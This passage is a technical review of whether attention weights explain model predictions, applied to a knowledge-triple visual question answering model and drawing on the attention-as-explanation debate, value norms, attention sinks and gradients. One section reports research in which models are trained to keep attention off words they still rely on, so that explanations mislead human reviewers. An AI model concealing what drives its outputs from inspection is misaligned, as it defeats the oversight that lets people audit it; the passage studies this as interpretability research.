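Kim and colleagues' published counts of triples by relation add up to 17,836, the number of questions in the dataset. About 54% have the relation "Subject", which links a thing to a category or topic, as in (fire hydrant, Subject, firefighting equipment) and (leopard, Subject, the symbol of the Democratic Republic of Congo). The natural question about such a triple names the category, which is the tail, and asks which thing in the picture belongs to it, so the answer is the head. Another 38% are biological classifications, such as (iguana, order, Squamata). These suit questions about which order or phylum an animal belongs to, where the answer is the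 tail.

In one exception, the question is which plant in the image belongs to the asparagus family, so it names the tail of a biological triple. Still, the questions that name the tail probably include far more "Subject" triples than those that name the head. Kim and colleagues don't break the groups down by relation.

A difference like this could produce the published result by itself. Suppose the layer puts 0.38 on the tail of a "Subject" triple and 0.43 on the tail of a biological one, whatever the question. Suppose also that a quarter of the questions naming the head have "Subject" triples, compared with three quarters of those naming the tail.

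| Group | Calculation | Average weight on tail | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question names the head | 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.43 | 0.4175 | 0.4174 |
| Question names the tail | 0.75 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.43 | 0.3925 | 0.3930 |

I chose these numbers to make the point.

The real split between relations could be quite different, but a layer unaffected by a question's wording could produce the same gap between the groups.

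The tail's lead in all three rows may have a similar explanation. Deng and colleagues describe earlier work on attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention whatever their content. In that work, some heads consistently attended to irrelevant image patches. Tail vectors in GEL-VQA could attract weight in a comparable way. Tails such as Chordata and Animalia belong to many triples, so their vectors have a different training history from the vector of a single animal. The layer may respond to that difference rather than to any need for "outcome information".

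A direct test would keep the triple fixed and change the question. For (lily of the valley, family, Asparagaceae), one question could ask which plant in the image belongs to the asparagus family, and another which family the lily of the valley belongs to. If the tail's weight fell for the first question, the wording would be responsible. Kim and colleagues already had a way to reword questions automatically. To check how robust the model was, they replaced words in the questions, for example "wife" with "spouse" or "person", and measured how the accuracy changed, but they don't report the attention weights for the reworded questions.

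### Whether the attention layer improves the answers

Kim and colleagues added the attention layer to strengthen what they call selective knowledge acquisition. If choosing between head, relation and tail helps the model, accuracy should be higher with the layer. They trained the model with and without the layer, on the correct triples in both cases.

| Questions | Accuracy without attention layer (%) | Accuracy with attention layer (%) | Change (points) |
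|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 48.07 ± 1.33 | 48.11 ± 1.50 | +0.04 |
| English | 51.64 ± 0.88 | 50.74 ± 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Korean | 53.40 ± 2.73 | 55.48 ± 1.89 | +2.08 |

The bilingual gain of 0.04 points amounts to about three questions in a test set of roughly 7,100. English accuracy fell and Korean accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues don't define the ± figures. These are probably standard deviations over five runs, because the study used five-fold validation, which repeats the experiment with different parts of the data held out. If so, the English and Korean changes are each about one and a half times their standard error, too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The Korean gain may be real, but the results overall give little reason to think that the layer's choices matter much for accuracy.

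The triple is still useful, since GEL-VQA does far worse without one. When the attention layer is removed, the model still receives all three component vectors and can learn how to use each one in the later layers. The versions with and without the layer were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show that a finished model could do without its attention layer. A network trained with the layer may depend on it.

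The published averages describe how the layer distributes its weight. Tails received somewhat more than a third and relations somewhat less, and tails received less when the question named them. Showing that GEL-VQA gives more weight to the part of a fact that the question leaves out also requires the fixed-triple comparison, and showing that its answers depend on that part requires measuring the answers themselves.

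## The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers who work on text models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. The tests they devised also apply to attention over knowledge triples. The early experiments are now dated, because most of them used small recurrent networks that sorted texts into a few classes. Nearly all the models in those experiments were text-only.

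A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and passes a running summary from each word to the next. The models in the dispute were usually bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text forwards and backwards and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. Each hidden state can contain information about every other word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Attention plots show the weights over the words, although the weights apply to the hidden states.

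### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained LSTMs on question answering, inference between sentences, and seven classification tasks with texts ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

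They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's τ compares its ranking with the attention ranking, pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

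Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

For the LSTMs, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out, depending on the task and the predicted class. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average τ with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the LSTMs because they mix information between words before the attention layer, so a weight on the hidden state for "waste" is partly a weight on the neighbouring words.

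One objection is that long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking these is arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that it should also have lowered τ between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, τ between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and either one. Jain and Wallace also concede that neither measure is the ground truth for importance.

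### Changing the weights

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. For one negative film review, the median change in the prediction was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to that maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted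 "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Jain and Wallace therefore argue that a plot of the original weights gives a misleading account of why the model called the review negative.

Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in a discharge summary reveal the diagnosis, and shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal when the model predicted diabetes. Weights may therefore matter more when the evidence is concentrated in a few items, as it can be when a single fact answers a question.

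Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed an item instead of redistributing the weights among all items. They set its weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they still summed to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. The main model computes attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences, and they tested the sentence-level attention.

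Removing the item with the most attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as it should if attention measures importance. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences can each reveal the topic. Removing a knowledge triple could likewise leave the answer unchanged if the model also learned that answer in training.

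Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. If attention ranks items well, removing only a few should change the decision. In all 16 models whose encoder mixes information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a dependable indicator.

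### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They first objected that no model had produced those weights. Jain and Wallace inserted them by hand, separately for each text, whereas in a real model a trained component computes the weights and the other layers have adapted to that component.

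Their other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". If two sets of weights lead to the same output, one can still correctly describe how the model reached it. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one number to keep constant. It would be surprising if no other set of weights gave the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed tests on six of the same classification tasks. The simplest is to train the network with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If it does as well as the original, the task didn't need learned attention. The F1 scores below combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

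| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.775 | 0.706 | −0.069 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | −0.039 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | −0.023 |
| Film reviews (single sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | −0.009 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | −0.008 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | −0.004 |

They dropped the last two tasks from the rest of the study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If the weights never mattered, it means little that the output stays the same when they are shuffled.

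They next trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable for single-sentence reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

Finally, they trained complete adversarial models. A second network *a* learned to imitate the predictions of the original network *b* while moving its attention weights away from the original ones:

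$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Training minimizes this quantity. TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how far apart the weights are, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. One set of parameters now had to work for all the texts, so the search was much more constrained.

On the four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter still obtained models that scored about as well as the originals but whose attention weights differed from the originals' by 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale that ends at 0.69. They conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than the search on individual texts had suggested.

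They also gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, using them as fixed values for how much each word counts. On IMDb reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the answer, except on the anaemia task, where the adversarial weights did just as well. The second network's success is evidence about the words and the task, but it can't rule out that the original LSTM relied on other words.

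### What each side means by "explanation"

Despite their opposing titles, both papers accept that an LSTM's attention weights agree poorly with gradients and leave-one-out, and that different weights can give nearly the same output. They disagree about how far the weights can change before predictions get worse, which is a factual question. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models are the better evidence on this because they are actual trained models.

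The rest of the dispute is largely about definitions. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify the inputs responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers ask only for a plausible account, not a faithful one. Several plausible accounts can coexist, and the way to test them is to ask people. But Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that worrying about alternative attention weights is reasonable under the stricter definition.

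A claim that a model used a particular fact falls under the stricter definition, so arguing that attention gives a plausible account doesn't support it. Tests that reweight hidden states don't settle the claim either, because they measure whether the output depends on the weights while every item stays in the model. Even when Serrano and Smith set a word's weight to zero, its neighbours' hidden states could still contain information about it. Of these tests, only leave-one-out removes the word itself.

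### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little weight on words that they still relied on. They chose a set of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

Here *m* is the total weight on the impermissible words. The penalty is zero when *m* is 0 and grows without limit as *m* approaches 1.

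In one task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. An LSTM scored 96.4% with the gendered words and 93.3% without them. Without the attention penalty, it put 50.3% of its attention weight on those words. After training with the penalty, it put only 0.08% on them and still scored 96.4%. The method also worked on BERT, a larger text-only model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, even when they penalised the head with the most weight on the forbidden words.

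Pruthi and colleagues trained models to identify a person's gender, then set the attention weights on pronouns to exactly zero. The LSTM still got over 99% right because its hidden states had already passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that couldn't mix information between words fell to about 50%. Before the weights were set to zero, the pronouns had still strongly affected this model's predictions despite their tiny weights, because it had learned longer vectors for them.

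Three graduate students then looked at the highlighted biographies. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown the original weights, and none when shown the manipulated weights. Three people are a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

The experiment shows that a model can rely heavily on an input while giving it a low attention weight. It doesn't show how often this happens when models aren't trained to mislead, and nobody has claimed that knowledge-based models are trained that way. Keeping the weight low also sometimes reduced accuracy. In a task where the model had to identify the sentiment of a review followed by an irrelevant sentence, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when it had to keep its attention weight off the review.

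### Replacing attention or repairing it

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered would use attention at all, when other methods exist for that purpose. These saliency methods include leave-one-out and "gradient times input", which for input vector $x_i$ and output score $f$ is

$$\nabla_{x_i}f\cdot x_i$$

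The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, and multiplying it by the input estimates how much that input contributed. This calculation covers the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point on that path. It requires one extra backward pass through the network, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have problems too. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change because the text is strange. A separate score for each word also can't show that several words matter only together, as the components of a triple do.

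They also question whether the dispute relied on the right tasks. In earlier experiments they review, random attention weights hardly hurt text classification, while uniform weights badly damaged machine translation. Attention seems to matter more when a model has to relate two sequences. Answering a question with retrieved facts is closer to translation in this respect, so the negative results may overstate the problem there. This argument applies to models such as Mucko, whose attention weights depend on the question. It doesn't apply to GEL-VQA if its attention layer really receives only the triple.

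Tutek and Šnajder tried to repair attention, after working out why shuffling has so little effect. Because the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, the final layer's score can be split up by word:

$$W\sum_i\alpha_ih_i+b=\sum_i\alpha_i(Wh_i+b)$$

Each term in brackets is the score the model would give if word *i* had all the weight. If these scores are nearly the same, changing the weights barely changes their average. The scores are often similar in an ordinary LSTM because even a neutral word's hidden state encodes the sentiment of the whole text.

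One of Tutek and Šnajder's remedies penalises the network when a word's hidden state strays far from the word's own input vector. On IMDb reviews, replacing the trained attention weights with uniform ones lowered an ordinary LSTM's F1 by 10.0 points. With the penalty, the same replacement lowered F1 by 56.2 points, while F1 with the trained weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The penalty had less effect on single-sentence reviews, where the drop grew from 2.8 to 7.0 points, and in networks with more layers. Training can therefore make predictions depend much more on the weights, which is necessary if the weights are to explain anything, but Tutek and Šnajder say the remedy is not foolproof.

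*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses "attention" to mean heat maps over photographs of birds, which methods such as Grad-CAM and LRP compute for an image classifier with no attention layer of the kind discussed here. Several of these are saliency methods like those that Bastings and Filippova discuss. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups and gave eight of the groups different kinds of explanation. People with heat maps were no better at judging when the classifier would be right or wrong than people with no explanation. Some other kinds of explanation did help, including examples of how the image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The result suggests that even an accurate map of importance may not help ordinary users, but it is not evidence about attention weights.

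### Larger models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested whether attention weights predict which sentences influence a language model's answer. They studied text-only models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They counted a sentence as influential if removing it made the answer less probable. Attention weights averaged over all heads predicted this effect poorly, especially for Phi-3.5-mini.

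They then gave each head its own coefficient. The score for source *i* is

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *ℓ* puts on the source and $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. To find the coefficients, they removed random halves of the input, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and fitted the scores to the measured effects. On new examples, the scores then predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that runs many removals for every single example.

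This result partly supports both sides. The weights contain information about what a model relies on, but the simple average obscures it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 64,000 runs with parts of the input removed to find out which heads to trust. Someone who plots the weights without this step doesn't know whether the plot shows a useful head.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of prepositions, articles and punctuation marks before the softmax in four small text-only language models. This raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at long ones, and Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though only two runs support that.

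Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't control it. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight per token rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a small change in absolute terms, and they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away. Their other main argument is based on the finding that Llama-3.2-1B's attention fades faster with distance than OPT-1.3B's and that it retrieves distant facts worse, which is what one would expect if attention did help retrieval.

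For image models, *CAMAL* (2026) applies a removal test like Serrano and Smith's. It deletes pixels from most to least attended and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. It also inserts pixels in the same order. Attention was more faithful when training had directed it to the relevant regions of the image. As with Tutek and Šnajder's repair, faithfulness depended on how the model was trained, so results for one model may not apply to another.

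Recent surveys differ in how strongly they question attention as an explanation of a prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites several studies that found standard attention unable to give true explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says more cautiously that attention scores may fail to identify the explanation, and that methods combining them with gradients generally do better.

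Some researchers still use averaged weights much as Kim and colleagues did. *Robustness is Important* (2025) gives the text-only Llama-3-8B tables of data to learn from and measures how the model's attention, averaged over 32 heads, is split among rows, variable names and variable values. The split differs significantly from an even one (p < 0.001), and the paper offers this as a "plausible explanation" for the model's sensitivity to how the data are arranged. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the significance test shows only that the weights are uneven, and even very uneven weights may not affect a model's output.

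The critics were right that raw or averaged weights do not reliably show what a model relied on, but the weights can still be informative, as the defenders argued. A model's developers have to test whether its weights are informative.

### Applying the tests to three weights

Most of these tests are easier with three components than with hundreds of words. Jain and Wallace had to sample random shuffles, but three weights have only six orderings, so a researcher can try them all on every question. Searching for adversarial weights is also simple, because in steps of 0.05 there are only 231 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among head, relation and tail, including the three that give everything to one component.

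The extreme settings are important because Kim and colleagues' published average weights are so even. The averages differ most for questions that name the head, but reordering them there would still change no component's weight by more than 0.159. The answer might therefore stay the same only because the weights had hardly changed.

Rank correlations need more care with three items, because Kendall's τ can then only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, and two random rankings agree perfectly one time in six. A match between the attention and leave-one-out rankings on a few sample questions is therefore almost no evidence of a link, but a match on half of several thousand questions would be strong evidence.

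There are two versions of the uniform baseline. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model with uniform weights to find out whether the task needs learned attention. Tutek and Šnajder put uniform weights into a trained model to find out whether that model depends on the weights it learned. On IMDb reviews, F1 fell by about 2 points in the first test and 10 in the second, so a model can depend on its learned weights even when a model trained without them would perform almost as well.

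Kim and colleagues ran neither test, but they came close to the first when they compared GEL-VQA with and without its attention layer. The layer gave almost no gain on bilingual questions, which by Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule is already a reason not to use its weights as an explanation. The comparison differs slightly from the first test because the version without the layer keeps the three component vectors separate, while uniform attention would blend them. A proper baseline would keep the layer, fix every weight at one third and train with the same five random seeds.

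GEL-VQA's self-attention layer has three rows of weights per attention head, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to reorder the weights within the rows. Averaging over the rows can also hide a strong pattern. If every component put all its weight on itself, each would receive an average weight of one third, and the published chart would look even. Replacing those weights with uniform ones would still change the model drastically, because all three outputs of the layer would become the same vector.

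Near-even weights can also be an artifact of training. Tutek and Šnajder found that their dot-product attention always produced uniform weights until they changed the random initial values. They suspect that the defaults were too small. GEL-VQA also uses dot-product attention, so it would be worth retraining it with larger initial values before interpreting how even its weights are.

In one respect, attention weights are easier to interpret in GEL-VQA than in the LSTMs. GEL-VQA's attention layer works directly on the ConvKB vectors, and the vector for Cnidaria is the same whichever head and relation accompany it. These vectors have not yet undergone the mixing that Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith blamed for much of the problem, so a weight on the tail applies only to the tail. The tokens of triples in a prompt do mix, so the objection applies fully to them.

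If GEL-VQA gave the same answer under every ordering of the three attention weights, the weights would be a poor guide to which component of the triple mattered. The model might still have taken the answer from the triple, because none of the weights is zero and the tail's vector therefore contributes under every ordering.

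## Second step: work out what a weight contributes to the answer

A component's contribution depends on both its published weight and its value vector. A component with a large weight contributes little if its value doesn't favour any particular answer, while one whose value strongly favours an answer can decide the outcome even with a modest weight.

### The contribution formula

Suppose a model computes its answer scores directly from the attention output, with a single linear layer. Each possible answer then has a learned vector $u$, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the attention output. The lead of answer A over answer B is the difference between their scores, and it splits into one term per component:

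$$\text{lead}=(u_A-u_B)\cdot\sum_i a_iv_i=\sum_i a_ic_i,\qquad c_i=(u_A-u_B)\cdot v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight on component *i*, $v_i$ is its value, and $c_i$ measures how far that value favours A over B, with a negative $c_i$ meaning it favours B. Tutek and Šnajder split a model's score by word in the same way to explain why shuffling the weights often changes the output so little.

In the example below, A is Cnidaria and B is Mollusca. The weights are Kim and colleagues' averages for questions that name the head, treated as if they came from one question. The *c* values are invented.

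| Component | Weight | *c* (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| jellyfish (head) | 0.3239 | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| phylum (relation) | 0.2587 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Cnidaria (tail) | 0.4174 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.18 |

Cnidaria leads by 1.18. The head supplies 82% of that lead and the tail only 7%, although the tail has the most weight. This invented model has learned to infer the phylum from the animal and barely uses the tail, which contains the answer, but a chart of its weights would suggest that it relies mostly on the tail.

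Changing the weights or removing components gives these leads. After each removal, the other two weights scale up to sum to 1 again.

| Change | Lead of Cnidaria over Mollusca |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| Every weight set to one third | 1.23 |
| Tail removed | 1.89 |
| Relation removed | 1.42 |
| Head removed | 0.31 |

Uniform weights barely change the lead, so the learned weights hardly matter here, even though the head matters a great deal.

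Removing the tail raises the lead, even though the tail's contribution is positive, because its weight passes to the other two components, which both favour Cnidaria more strongly. The lead is a weighted average of the *c* values, so removing a component and rescaling the remaining weights raises the lead whenever that component's *c* is below the average. Replacing the tail's value with zeros and leaving the weights unchanged instead lowers the lead to 1.10. Whether ablating the tail raises or lowers the lead therefore depends on what replaces it, and a paper that reports an ablation needs to specify this.

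The *c* values also depend on the rival answer. The relation "phylum" may contribute little to separating Cnidaria from Mollusca, since both are phyla, but a lot to separating Cnidaria from Squamata, which is an order. A component can contribute a lot to one comparison and nothing to another, even though its weight is the same in both.

Multiplying average weights by average *c* values doesn't give the average contributions either. If the tail gets most of its weight on questions where its *c* is near zero, it can have the highest average weight and still contribute almost nothing.

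### Why the sum fails in real models

GEL-VQA multiplies the triple's vector, entry by entry, by a vector made from the image and the question. If a linear layer followed, the formula would still hold, but each *c* would change with the photograph. Suppose $u_A-u_B$ is (1, −1) and the tail's value is (2, 1). If one photograph gives the multipliers (1, 0.5), the tail's *c* is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. If another gives (0.2, 1.5), it is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, so the same tail with the same weight counts against the answer. GEL-VQA's contributions can also depend on the question, even if its attention weights don't.

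The next stage makes it even harder to treat the answer as a sum of separate contributions. Kim and colleagues score the answers with a small network that contains a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose one unit in that network receives 1 from the head and 1 from the tail, subtracts 1.5, and passes on the result if it is positive. The unit passes on 0.5 when both components are present and 0 when only one is. Removing either component therefore lowers the output by the full 0.5, so the two losses add up to twice what the unit produced. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the 0.5 between head and tail.

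A component has a separate value, and therefore a separate *c*, in each attention head, so averaging across heads before multiplying the weight by *c* can give the wrong contribution. Suppose the tail has a weight of 0.9 in one head, where its *c* is 0, and 0.1 in another, where its *c* is 4. Its total contribution is 0.4. Averaging first gives a weight of 0.5 and a *c* of 2, for a total of 2.0 over the two heads, which is five times too much. Averaging over the three rows of weights in each of GEL-VQA's attention heads can mislead in the same way.

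Many attention layers also have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the attention weights. If GEL-VQA's attention layer has such a connection, the tail's vector could affect the answer even if its weight is zero.

In larger models, earlier layers have usually mixed information from different items too. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) also describes this as a limitation of attention weights. For a triple in a prompt, the *c* of the tokens for "Cnidaria" may come partly from "jellyfish".

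### Correcting for the length of the value

One repair is to multiply each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the measure

$$\lVert a_i f(x_i)\rVert,\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

where $f(x)$ is the item's value after the layer has converted it into the form that it passes on. A heavily weighted item then gets a low score if its vector is very short.

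They applied the measure to BERT, a text-only model, with 992 sequences from Wikipedia. BERT puts large weights on the separator token, which marks where one passage ends and the next begins. The converted vectors for this token are short, and they tend to be shorter where the weight is larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator contributes little by this measure. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

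The correction also showed that BERT plays down common words through their values. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with weight (0.06). A knowledge-based model could play down common tails such as Animalia in the same way, and a chart of weights wouldn't show it.

In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues used the measure to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for raw weights. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. People made the reference alignments, so the test mostly measures plausibility. The translation model may have relied on words that a person wouldn't align.

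This measure covers only the attention mechanism. A follow-up by the same team, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added residual connections and the layers that rescale each vector to the analysis. In the text-only models it examined, mixing between tokens through attention changed the internal vectors less than researchers had assumed.

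A more basic limitation is that the corrected score uses a value's length but ignores its direction. In the contribution formula, a long value at right angles to $u_A-u_B$ has a *c* of zero, and a long value pointing opposite to $u_A-u_B$ favours the other answer. The corrected score would be equally high in both cases.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an attention sink, meaning that it draws attention whatever the surrounding text. An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add. The head can put that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) collects evidence of such small values from BERT, image models and larger language models.

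*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports attention weights for a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. In one early layer, the token that marks the start of the input gets 0.780 of the attention, the language tokens get 0.112 and the image tokens get 0.012.

| Tokens | Attention weight | Length of value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.780 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
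| Language | 0.112 | 6.19 (median) | 0.69 |
| Image | 0.012 | 12.50 (median) | 0.15 |

The products are rough estimates because they combine total weights with median lengths. By these estimates, the start token contributes slightly less than the language tokens, despite having seven times their weight. It does have some effect, since replacing its value with zeros changed the robot's actions.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models, which look alike on an attention map. One has a value vector less than a fifth of the ordinary length, which lets a head add almost nothing to the output. The other, which they call a broadcast sink, has a value vector of ordinary length and adds nearly the same vector to every position in the image.

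They then intervened on both kinds. Replacing the value of a do-nothing sink with zeros had little effect on the model's final image vectors, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted them much more, because the weight had to go to tokens with real content. Similarly, in the invented jellyfish example, removing the tail changed the lead far more than the tail's own contribution would suggest.

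For broadcast sinks, replacing the value with zeros changed the final vectors, but inserting the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting the value of an ordinary token. The final vectors therefore depended on the sink's contribution, but that contribution was largely the same for every image. The same could be true of a component of a triple. If GEL-VQA's tail vectors all added a similar vector that the later layers depend on, removing the tail would hurt accuracy even if the model never distinguished Cnidaria from Mollusca.

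Two other papers also give reason not to dismiss sinks just because their value vectors are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that in text-only language models these vectors point in unusual directions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that suppressing the sink pattern in multimodal models didn't improve their performance.

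Sinks make the raw weights on triples in a prompt misleadingly small. If the start token gets 0.78, a fact with a weight of 0.05 has almost a quarter of the remaining weight. Some systems therefore discard sinks before using attention to select evidence, as Morini and colleagues do in *Look Twice*. GEL-VQA has no start token, so even an attention head that contributes nothing has to put its weight on the triple's head, relation or tail. Measuring the lengths of the three value vectors would show whether the tail's 0.4174 includes weight that contributes little to the answer.

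### Gradients and the sign of a contribution

Another repair multiplies each weight by a gradient, which measures how much the answer's score would change if that weight changed slightly:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial a_i}$$

In the jellyfish example, the gradient of the lead with respect to a weight is $c_i$, so attention times gradient gives exactly the contributions in the table (0.97, 0.13 and 0.08). In a real model, the gradient also depends on the image features and the later layers, and it can be negative.

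Chrysostomou and Aletras compared ways of ranking words by removing the top-ranked word from a text and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. On average over five text-only datasets, 5.4% of decisions changed when words were ranked by dot-product attention weight, and 8.2% when they were ranked by attention times gradient. For another common type of attention, the figures were 8.4% and 11.7%. Multiplying by the gradient clearly helps, but a single word seldom decides the class of a text, so this test can't show how well the method would work on a question that depends on one fact.

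A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can misstate the effect of removing a whole component. In the ReLU example, the unit outputs 0.5, but attention times gradient assigns 1 each to the head and the tail because it doesn't account for the threshold of 1.5 that they had to reach together.

Raw attention weights have a further problem, because they are never negative. They can't distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for this. It takes the item $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and measures how the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$ changes without it:

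$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If the item supported the answer, removing it lowers the model's confidence and ΔC is positive. A violation occurs when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. For raw attention, a violation means that removing the most attended item made the model more confident.

The table shows how often violations occurred on two text-only datasets, Yelp (restaurant and business reviews) and AG News, and on VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images.

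| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient, without its size | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

On VQA 2.0, the most attended item counted against the answer 40% of the time. That is close to the roughly 50% one would expect if the item were irrelevant and removing it moved the confidence up or down at random. Multiplying attention by the gradient reduces the rate to 6%, but only when both the size and the sign of the gradient are used. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector doesn't solve the problem, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. In two of the visual question answering models, the top item under the length-corrected weights still counted against the answer about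 40% of the time, much like the top item under the raw weights.

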